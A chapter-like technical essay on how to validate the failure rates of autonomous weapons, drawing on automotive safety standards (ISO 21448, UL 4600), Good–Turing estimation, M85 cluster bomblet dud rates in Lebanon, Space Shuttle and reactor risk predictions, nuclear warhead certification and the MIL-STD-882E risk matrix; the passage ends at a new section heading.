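Carmakers must also deal with conditions they have not listed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard that covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is a "triggering condition". Dust at dusk combined with a lorry carrying a roof rack would be a triggering condition for the radar-hunting munition.

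The standard's four areas depend on whether engineers know about a scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The munition could have these examples:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A radar vehicle alone in open desert | A lorry with a roof rack on a dusty evening |
| Unknown | A herd of camels, which nobody modelled and the munition ignores | A lorry with a satellite dish |

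Engineers try to shrink the unknown hazardous area. Once they discover the dishes, the scenario is known, but it remains hazardous until they repair the software or forbid its use in places with such lorries.

According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios must also meet the acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer must monitor the cars after release. An acceptance criterion may be a rate drawn from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given distance. Engineers use it to derive a validation target, such as a long test drive without any hazardous behaviour. For a criterion of one dangerous event per million kilometres, the zero-failure formula gives a target of about 3 million kilometres. Engineers don't have to list the unknown conditions for this test, because representative roads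 will contain them in roughly the right proportions.

Simulated kilometres cannot support this argument, because simulated roads contain only what programmers put into them. Koopman (2018) makes the same criticism of closed test tracks in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. A weapon's testers would therefore have to rely on the thousands of camera flights described earlier.

The standard also gives engineers little help in judging whether a set of scenarios is complete. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that it contains 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no measure of coverage and no technique for generating scenarios. They reviewed 159 papers on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. The most common approach was to derive scenarios from recorded data, so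 it can reproduce only what somebody has already recorded.

ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. This is sensible for cars, because a separate standard covers attacks on their software. But it means an army cannot rely on ISO 21448 for an argument about an enemy who designs decoys.

### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, it requires a safety case, which a British defence standard defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers decide what "safe" means and have to defend that choice. Long lists of prompts remind them of unusual conditions they might forget, but the safety case will still omit any condition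 that the prompts don't include and the developers don't think of.

Under UL 4600, developers should also add up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen observe that carmakers tend to judge each hazard separately. Suppose an army accepts any hazard that causes an unintended engagement in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses. A weapon with 1,000 separate hazards, each with a rate of 1 in a million, would pass every check but still cause an unintended engagement in about 1 in 1,000 uses.

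Koopman and Widen give examples of how ordinary an unlisted condition can be. A robotaxi following a long bus with a bend in the middle tracked only the front half and drove into the back half. Many robotaxis were stranded on a city street after people at a concert on a different street overloaded the phone network. A careful analyst would have listed buses and concerts, but might not have thought of the bend or the phone network.

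They also argue that showing a vehicle is safe under stated conditions is not enough when no driver is there to keep it within them. The vehicle has to notice when conditions have changed and respond safely. In many situations, an autonomous weapon can respond safely by simply holding fire. But Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the weapon may not notice that it should hold fire. If it holds fire whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, an enemy can protect a tank by making it look unfamiliar.

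### Surprises that keep arriving

Engineers usually deal with unlisted conditions by testing, fixing whatever goes wrong and testing again. In a 2018 talk, Koopman shows how this can fail by comparing two hypothetical self-driving cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind turns up about ten times, and engineers can hope to fix them all.

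The second car faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing again produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and they cover only about 1 per cent of the kinds that exist. If the engineers fix every one, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this one, each kind of rare event adds a negligible amount of risk, but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the total.

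Developers would have far fewer uses of a weapon to learn from. Suppose it has 1,000 weaknesses, each of which causes an unintended engagement once in a million uses, so the total rate is 1 in 1,000. A war with 10,000 uses would reveal about ten of these weaknesses, each through an unintended engagement, and repairing all ten would remove 1 per cent of the risk. The repairs may also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

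Whether surprises follow such a distribution has to be tested, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his 2018 slide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. They found that random variation in the behaviour of human drivers and automated cars follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They blame poor modelling of this tail for simulators' frequent failure to reproduce realistic collision rates. But they studied how extreme known kinds of behaviour become, while Koopman's argument is about how many kinds of surprise exist, and neither has been measured for weapons.

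Koopman's two cars produce the same number of surprises in testing, but the first car's log contains many repeats and the second's almost none. Statisticians can use this difference to estimate how much the testing has missed.

### Good–Turing estimation

Alan Turing devised the method for wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose an army has logged 2,000 sorties and assigned each to one type of condition. Forty types appear in the log exactly once. The estimated probability that the next sortie will bring a type not yet in the log is

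$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{40}{2{,}000} = 2\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types that appeared once and $N$ is the number of sorties.

To see why, take one sortie out of the log at random and ask whether its type appears among the other 1,999. It doesn't if the sortie was one of the 40, which happens 2 per cent of the time. The algebra gives the same answer. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of types that appear once and the probability of a new type next time are

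$$\mathbb{E}[n_1] = \sum_i N p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad P(\text{new}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N.$$

Dividing the first by $N$ gives almost exactly the second. The analyst does not need to list the missing types or guess how many there are. In Koopman's examples, the same calculation shows that almost none of the first car's further surprises would be of a new kind, compared with about 99 per cent of the second car's.

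The 2 per cent is an estimate, not a bound. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. The weapon may also handle a new type correctly. If the simulator properly represents every type in the log, only new types lie outside it, so failures under missing conditions can occur in no more than about 3 per cent of sorties. If the weapon fails in one new type out of 100, that limit falls to about 3 in 10,000, but the one-in-100 rate is a guess about conditions nobody has seen.

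Three per cent is far too high a limit for a weapon that should fail less than once in 10,000 uses. Even if every type in the log appeared more than once, the army would need about 30,000 sorties to show that new types occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sorties. These can at least be reconnaissance flights, which use no munitions and put nobody on the ground at risk of a wrong attack.

The estimate assumes that the sorties are independent draws from the operational distribution $P$. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 took place during one dust storm. Dust storms then appear 50 times in the log, so they are not among the 40 types that appear only once, although the army has seen only one storm. If most rare conditions arrive in such clusters, few types will appear only once and the estimate will be too low.

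The estimate $n_1/N$ also assumes fixed categories. If an analyst records the sun's angle to a hundredth of a degree, every sortie is unique and $n_1/N$ is 100 per cent. An analyst who puts all lorries in one category may find no new types, even after the first lorry with a dish appears. The categories should reflect the differences that affect the weapon's recognition software, but nobody knows those in advance.

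The method fails when an enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy sees the first attacks, builds a new decoy and uses it in 10 per cent of later sorties. The decoy's probability was zero throughout the logged period, so the 40 could not reflect it. The estimate of 2 per cent may have been correct for the conditions that produced the log, but it no longer applies. The army can still use the estimate to detect such a change. If the estimate still held, the next 500 sorties should reveal about ten new types. If the army sees 30, conditions have probably changed and it should stop relying on the old figure.

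### Coverage by continuity

When every factor is a known physical quantity, testers can sometimes cover infinitely many scenarios with a finite number of runs. They need to know how fast the outcome can change. With $m(x)$ again as the weapon's margin in scenario $x$, suppose that engineers can prove

$$|m(x)-m(y)| \le K\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

for any two scenarios $x$ and $y$. A run with margin $m(x)$ then rules out failure in every scenario whose factors differ from those of $x$ by a total of less than $m(x)/K$.

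In the earlier example, the munition must stay inside an assigned area. Each factor, such as wind speed, ranges from 0 to 20, and changing any factor by one unit moves the munition by at most 5 metres. If every run ends more than 10 metres inside the boundary, the munition would also stay inside in any scenario that differs from one of those runs by a total of 2 units or less. With wind as the only factor, five runs can cover the whole range. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with each added factor, because there are more combinations of values to cover and small changes in several factors can add up.

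| Factors | Values to test per factor | Runs on an even grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 15 | 3,375 |
| 5 | 25 | 9.8 million |
| 10 | 50 | 98 million billion |

Testers can use fewer runs where the margin is large, but the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the number of factors. They can also search for the smallest margin instead of filling a grid. Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, did this for a Segway, a two-wheeled machine that had to drive to one goal and then another without tilting more than 0.7 radians. Five numbers described each scenario: the positions of the two goals and the time of the switch. The smallest margin they found in 300 simulated runs was 0.225 radians. In 300 matched runs, the simulator's error stayed within 0.125 radians at least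 95 per cent of the time. Since the margin was larger than this error, they concluded that the real Segway would stay within its tilt limit with a probability of at least 95 per cent in every scenario. It did so in all seven real runs of the worst scenario they found.

The conclusion depends on the search having found the true worst case, which they assumed because the result had stopped improving. They also took the 95 per cent directly from the sample. If 15 of the 300 runs (5 per cent) exceeded the error limit, the true share exceeding it could be almost 8 per cent.

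A tiny change to an image can change a classifier's output, so a correct result on one image may show almost nothing about similar ones. Koopman's 2018 slides include a photograph of a bus that the recognition network AlexNet identified correctly, and an altered version that it did not. The difference is so slight that the slide shows it magnified. Each pixel is also a factor that tests would have to vary. An image of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 such factors, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{12{,}041}$ possible images.

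Researchers had to search for that change to the bus, and random noise of the same size would rarely have the same effect. A classifier can therefore work well on average even though no continuity argument covers it. But Koopman also reports problems with natural changes such as haze, and a network that failed to detect a person standing next to a light pole. Testers could describe scenes by haze and sun angle instead of by pixels, which would leave few enough factors to test on a grid. They would then need a proven limit on how fast the classifier's output changes with haze, which test results alone cannot supply.

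Continuity also covers only the listed factors, so a proof based on lorries without satellite dishes does not extend to lorries with them.

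## How have predicted failure rates compared with failures in use?

Comparing predicted failure rates with failures in use requires a recorded prediction and a count of failures over many uses. Few autonomous weapons have both. Artillery bomblets, the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors do. None of these selects its own targets, but their engineers also had to predict failures in use from tests or models.

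### M85 bomblets in southern Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and opens several hundred metres above the ground, scattering them over the target. Each should explode when it lands. If the impact fuse fails, a self-destruct device should set the bomblet off a few seconds later. If that fails too, the bomblet is a dud, and it can kill someone long afterwards. In April 2007 one killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata. People can count duds because they stay on the ground, although a dud is a different kind of failure from an unintended engagement.

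Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent of M85s became duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent, the figure from British acceptance tests. A trial of the British stock in 2005 gave 2.3 per cent, and the Ministry of Defence then combined the two sets of results into an average of 1.9 per cent. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 of its own M85s at a test range and found 104 duds, or 1.11 per cent.

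Israel used the M85 in its war with Hezbollah that summer. King and colleagues examined six places where it had landed and could calculate a failure rate for three of them.

| Site | Bomblets from shells that opened normally | Duds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | at most 196 | 19 | at least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, there were 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or nearly 11 per cent. At the rate in the Norwegian trial, 392 bomblets would have left about four duds.

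### Disputes over the count

Israel did not release its firing records, so King and colleagues estimated the number of bomblets from the empty shell casings and base parts they found. At the first site, they based the rate on four shells but thought three more likely, which would raise it to about 13 per cent. At the second, one dud may have come from a shell that hit the ground unopened, and excluding that dud lowers the rate to 10.9 per cent.

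They counted only shells that opened normally, which made a much bigger difference. At Bafliyah, three more shells opened too low or not at all and left another 43 duds. Including those raises the site's rate to 25 per cent. The higher rate is the relevant one for the people who have to clear the field, although a manufacturer can reasonably say that a badly set shell fuse is not the bomblet's fault.

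The choice of sites could have made the rate look too high. Clearance teams reported a site only if they had found duds there, as King and colleagues acknowledge. If 1.11 per cent of bomblets fail independently, 58 per cent of shells leave no duds, and the failure rate among the remaining shells is about 2.6 per cent. This bias can therefore more than double the measured rate for single shells, but it can't raise it from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. At the Norwegian rate, only about one shell in 60,000 would leave six or more duds, as the one at Bafliyah did. Independence is doubtful, however, because bomblets in one shell share the same storage, handling and spin. If some shells are much worse than others, a sample of sites with known duds will include too many of the worse shells.

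The average failure rate for all the M85s in Lebanon may have been below 10 per cent. After a quick clearance at another site, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent, but expected a full search to find more duds. In the news article *Lebanon*, Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations clearance programme in southern Lebanon, put the average at 6 per cent or more, which is over five times the Norwegian figure.

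King and colleagues also risked counting the wrong type of bomblet. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has made M85s with and without a self-destruct device, and clearance teams used the same name for both. The researchers photographed the duds to make sure they counted only those with the device. Their study argues against exempting such bomblets from the cluster munitions treaty that governments were then negotiating, so it was not neutral in the dispute. But one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the site reports give enough detail for critics to redo the calculations.

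Some manufacturers and governments avoid the argument by quoting a "hazardous dud rate", which counts only bomblets that had armed themselves before failing. For the M85 it was 0.06 per cent. That definition would have reduced the 104 duds in the Norwegian trial to 9. But when testers put unarmed M85 duds from the trials into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, 19.4 per cent exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bomblets.

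### What the Norwegian trial left out

A shortage of trials can't explain the gap between the failure rates in the Norwegian tests and in Lebanon. If the bomblets failed independently of one another, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the Norwegian rate runs from about 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. That interval applies to further firings of the same stock on the same range, but the bomblets used in Lebanon came from different stock and were fired elsewhere.

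The Norwegians fired at flat ground covered with hard gravel, which sets off an impact fuse more reliably than mud, snow or branches, which cushion the landing. The firing charge also mattered, because a stronger charge spins the shell faster and puts more stress on the fuses. The dud rate was 1.47 per cent with the strongest charge in the trial, which gave a muzzle speed of 791 metres per second. Israel and Britain have guns with longer barrels, which can reach 930 metres per second.

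But these differences don't fully explain the results from Lebanon. The ground there was mostly hard and stony, the bomblets had been well stored, and the Israeli gunners were on home territory and not under fire. King and colleagues list many ways an M85 can fail, including damage as the bomblets leave the shell, but don't determine how much each contributed. They expect the failure rate to be even higher on soft ground or with poorly stored bomblets.

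In Norway, only 9 of the 104 duds had armed, while in Lebanon about half had. Armed duds therefore made up roughly 1 in 1,000 bomblets in Norway and 1 in 20 in Lebanon, a fiftyfold increase, while unarmed duds increased only about fivefold. In an armed dud, both the impact fuse and the self-destruct device have failed. The two share a detonator, so one bad detonator makes both fail.

The Norwegian trial could give only a rough measure of how well the back-up self-destruct device worked, although the claims about the M85 rested on it. The impact fuse did so well on gravel that only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets depended on the device, and it worked in 26 of them. Its true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 58 to 86 per cent. A million simulated engagements can have the same weakness if the weapon's safety depends on a function that only a few dozen of them use.

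Reported failure rates for older bomblets in use were also higher than the claimed rates. King and colleagues write that the claimed rates for bomblets without a self-destruct device were usually 2 to 6 per cent, while clearance organisations in several countries reported 10 to 30 per cent or more. Norwegian People's Aid estimates a failure rate of at least 20 per cent for the American M42 and M46 in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*.

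### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew. According to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight before the accident, and managers had put it at 1 in 100,000.

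NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68. Two losses are too few to fix the rate precisely (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19), but they are enough to choose between the two estimates. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

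The managers' figure was not based on a calculation. A NASA safety document that Feynman quotes argued that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* reports that NASA used mathematical risk analysis in the Apollo programme, dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic, and designed the Shuttle without it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

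Yet NASA had useful statistics. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that somewhat below 1 in 100 was possible with special care. The Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, so its risk from them was double the rate for a single rocket. Over the whole program, one booster failed in 270 uses. The earlier record therefore somewhat overstated the risk, though a single failure is weak evidence, and it was far more accurate than the managers' estimate.

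Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is equivalent to 500 missions, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, and the managers again said 1 in 100,000. No Shuttle was lost through a main engine in 405 engine-flights, but that only limits the risk of such a loss to below about 1 in 135 per engine per flight. All three estimates are below that limit, so we can't tell from the record of losses which was right.

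NASA had a model of the part that destroyed Challenger, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its boosters. Hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights, and engineers fitted a curve to predict the depth of erosion, although the measurements used for the fit differed from it by as much as a factor of two in either direction. Officials cited a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He argued that any erosion showed that nobody understood what was happening in the joint, so nobody could predict how deep it would go next time.

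### What a better model would have predicted

The Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that NASA estimated the shuttle's risk at 1 in 10,000 before Challenger, not 1 in 100,000, and that a study just after the accident estimated it at 1 in 78. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects several other predictions. Most of the later ones come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the sequences of events that could destroy the vehicle, estimate the probability of each and add the probabilities.

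| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|
| Analysis by Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Analysis by Weatherwax | 1 in 35 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full risk assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| NASA's retrospective estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The last figure comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which used NASA's final risk model, informed by 30 years of flights and both accidents, to estimate the risk of the early missions. A press report copied on the space history site collectSPACE says a NASA study of the same question found slightly different risks of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. By either account, the chance that all of the first 24 flights would succeed was only about 7 to 12 per cent. Their success was also poor evidence of safety, because by the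 zero-failure formula, 24 flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8.5.

The retrospective figure comes from a model built with knowledge of what had gone wrong, not from an observed failure rate. To estimate how well a careful analyst could have predicted the risk at the time, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model whatever NASA had learned from the two accidents and recalculated. By this estimate, the actual risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, the predicted risk would have been about 1 in 50.

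A thorough analysis of the Shuttle's risk would have missed the danger from the O-rings and from the insulating foam that later led to the loss of Columbia, and its estimate would have been wrong by a factor of five. The managers had no analysis at all, and their estimate was wrong by a factor of about 10,000. Anyone who cites the Shuttle as an argument against modelling has to account for how much a model would have improved on the managers' estimate.

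Hamlin found that the Shuttle became little safer with experience over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The risk then fell in steps, by about 40 per cent after the redesign that followed Challenger and by about 35 per cent after Columbia. It also rose once, by about 80 per cent, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to strike the vehicle. That change would have made any earlier risk assessment out of date.

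### Reactors and launch rockets

Modelling has been more accurate for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full modern risk assessment, predicted that a US commercial reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

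The comparison is rough. The study covered American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened at one. Even if the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, there would have been a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents. The observed rate also depends on when the counting stops. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues regard only Fukushima as the kind of accident the analysts had foreseen. On that view, the rate of foreseen accidents was 1 in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction, and the rest of the gap came from things outside the model, such as poor control-room instruments and operators who took harmful actions.

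Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of launch rockets with later ones rather than with written predictions. They used the early excess to measure dangers that the designers had not known about or had underrated. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were designed in great haste, the total risk at first was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk. For Delta, there was almost no difference. Its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, whose failures in five of its first ten launches had already revealed the major unexpected problems.

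In all these programmes, engineers fixed each new cause of failure as it appeared, and the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights. This is more encouraging than Koopman's example of a car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, in which a thousand repairs hardly reduce the risk. Rockets seem to have fewer ways of failing, or their engineers make repairs that prevent more kinds of failure. After the Columbia accident, for instance, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, which also helped against damage from small meteoroids. By contrast, retraining a recognition program to ignore lorries with satellite dishes may not stop it from misidentifying other lorries.

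### Nuclear warheads without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead on 23 September 1992, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, has to judge by other means whether they would work. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the NNSA's laboratories began developing a common method for this in 2001, called the quantification of margins and uncertainties, and the NNSA endorsed it as its principal method.

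The method divides an explosion into stages, each with a "gate" that the warhead must pass. In a thermonuclear warhead, for example, a first explosion, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains the calculation for this gate. Let $V$ be the best estimate of the primary's energy at the low end of its design range, and $T$ the best estimate of the minimum needed. If $V$ could really be lower by $U_1$ and $T$ higher by $U_2$, then

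$$M = V - T, \qquad U = U_1 + U_2,$$

and the designers want the margin $M$ to be well above the uncertainty $U$. With invented values of 10 for $V$, 6 for $T$, 1 for $U_1$ and 1.5 for $U_2$, the margin is 4, the uncertainty is 2.5, and the ratio $M/U$ is 1.6.

Converting a ratio of 1.6 into a failure probability requires knowing what the uncertainties mean, and the laboratories had no agreed definition when the National Research Council examined the method. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the chance of failing the gate is about 1 in 75 when each stated uncertainty is one standard deviation, and about 1 in 220,000 when each is two. The errors may not follow bell curves, since many come from ignorance of the physics.

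The simulation codes for nuclear weapons contain four adjustable settings, known as knobs, that stand in for processes the laboratories do not understand in detail. Scientists set the knobs so that the code reproduces measurements from underground tests. They also use those tests to find out how wrong the code can be, because only comparison with experiment can measure a model's error, according to the National Research Council. The United States had carried out 1,030 nuclear tests by 1992, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, but no army has a comparable archive for an autonomous weapon.

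The test archive covers only warheads that were exploded. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* accepts that designers could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it were close enough to tested designs, but recommends that the laboratories find ways to measure "closeness". Existing warheads also gradually become less like the tested ones as their materials age. With QMU, designers can track $M/U$ over time and replace a part, such as a gas bottle, before the margin becomes too small.

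The National Research Council judged the method sound and valuable, but found that it depends on expert judgment, that the lists of gates were incomplete and that the codes left out some physical effects. A senior manager at Sandia, one of the laboratories, told the Council that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and not a reality. That was in the late 2000s, and the laboratories may have improved the method since.

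No outside check can settle how accurate predictions of nuclear warhead performance are. In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that the laboratory heads and the responsible military commander had again certified the warheads as reliable, TASS reports. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration added that it carries out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. Those tests can reveal a bad component, but nobody has compared a predicted nuclear explosion with a new one for 34 years, so the annual certificates record expert agreement rather than a success rate. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment has a milder form of this problem, because pilots cannot fly against real air defences as dense as the simulated ones.

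President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing in October 2025. Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the government had still not decided what a test programme would look like. Testers would learn little about reliability from a few explosions if they recorded only success or failure, because three successes rule out only a failure rate above 63 per cent. Measuring the energy released would be much more useful, since scientists could compare the results with the codes' predictions.

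### What separates the better predictions

The best estimates came from the record of similar machines in similar use. Feynman's figures for rockets and engines started from thousands of flights and hundreds of engine firings, some of which had failed. Delta's designers could use the record of the Thor rocket. The M85's testers also had thousands of real firings, but their predicted failure rate was wrong by a factor of five to ten. Testing real hardware is therefore not enough if the testers choose the gun and the ground it fires onto. For an autonomous weapon, camera flights over the region where it will operate would be better evidence than more live firings on a tidy test range.

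Stable conditions also helped make the predictions accurate. Rockets of one type fly much the same path each time, and a warhead sits in controlled storage. When NASA changed how it applied foam, the risk rose sharply. Software updates and a new theatre of war change conditions far more than that, and an enemy will keep changing them deliberately. The Patriot system involved in the 2003 shootdowns was designed for one mix of air traffic and used in another.

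Engineers also need to hear about failures. When a rocket is lost, its makers notice and investigate. Clearance teams and farmers found the M85 duds, while the Israeli army kept the firing records. If an autonomous weapon attacks a bus behind enemy lines, its developers may likewise be left with a log that records a successful attack on a military vehicle.

Driverless cars have advantages on all these points, because companies can record what happens on the same streets every day and learn of most crashes. Even so, driving simulators often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates.

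Benjamin and colleagues used their cases to derive a rule of thumb for new systems. When there is little time pressure, the technology is familiar and managers put safety first, they suggest assuming that the unknown risks are about as large as the known ones, which doubles the calculated total. They suggest multiplying the calculated total by about five for new technology developed under significant time pressure by an organisation that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, and by ten in the most extreme conditions. A weapon rushed into a war could easily belong in the last group, and the M85's gap was also about tenfold.

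Even multiplying a simulated failure rate by ten may leave it much too low. Most of the calculated risks behind the rule were between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per flight, and no enemy was trying to make the rockets fail. For the radar-hunting munition, the unmodelled satellite dishes alone made the real rate 2,000 times the simulated limit. Benjamin and colleagues also note that most of their data come from the space programme.

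These cases are not a random sample. Commissions investigate accidents and clearance teams go where the duds are, while accurate predictions seldom get a report. The gaps of four, five and ten times may therefore be larger than is typical of engineering predictions. The typical gap for autonomous weapons may be larger still, because the technology is newer, its makers have fewer past failures to learn from, and the weapons face an opponent.

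## Should a weapon be accepted on its worst case or its probability of failure?

Officials who approve an autonomous weapon may have to rely on a predicted failure rate that is off by at least as much as the M85's was. They can set a limit on the probability of failure and accept the weapon if the evidence puts the probability below that limit. Or they can disregard the probability and accept the weapon only if the harm a failure could do is tolerable. Existing military rules combine the two approaches.

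### The risk matrix of MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, relies mainly on probability. Engineers grade each of a system's hazards by severity and probability, which together determine its level of risk. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible below that. The standard's example probabilities apply to the whole life of one item, which for a munition that flies once is close to the probability per use.

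| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
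| Eliminated (cannot occur) | None | None | None | None |

The matrix determines how senior someone must be to accept each level of risk, but it does not forbid any level. Under the Department's acquisition rules, only the acquisition executive of the army, navy or air force can accept a high risk. The executive in charge of a group of programmes can accept a serious risk, and the manager of the individual programme can accept a medium or low one. For high and serious risks, a representative of the future users must also agree.

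An unintended engagement that could kill someone is always graded catastrophic in severity. If it happens once in 500 uses, the risk is graded high. About 3,000 trials without such an engagement would support a rate below 1 in 1,000 and lower the grade to serious. The grade doesn't drop again until the rate reaches 1 in a million, so reducing the rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500,000 would save many lives in a large fleet without changing the grade.

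A 2005 presentation to the NDIA, a US association of defence companies, describes these numbers as "Done by committee (like a camel)". There were too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the committee jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a figure that came from munitions work and seemed unattainable. The presentation also notes that the numbers in the previous edition were for an individual item, not a fleet. If an army uses 10,000 munitions that each have a "remote" 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking the wrong target, it should expect five such attacks.

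The severity scale is a bigger problem for autonomous weapons because its top category, "catastrophic", starts at one death. A failure that kills one driver therefore gets the same grade as an equally likely failure that kills 200 people in a market. The matrix also grades each hazard separately, so analysts can turn one "high" risk into ten "serious" ones by listing an error that occurs in 5 out of 1,000 uses as ten errors that each occur in 5 out of 10,000.

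When analysts have no data, they can choose a probability level by its verbal description, such as "unlikely, but possible". This lets a programme go ahead without a measured failure rate, but it also gives managers some reason to call a risk improbable if they want to accept it without asking a superior.

The standard dates from 2012, and a successor is being prepared. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the September 2023 version as the most current. A 2024 presentation to the NDIA outlined plans for editions F and G and reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still refers to edition E. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, programmes must include the hazards of artificial intelligence and autonomous weapon systems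 in their safety assessments.

### Why software gets no failure probability

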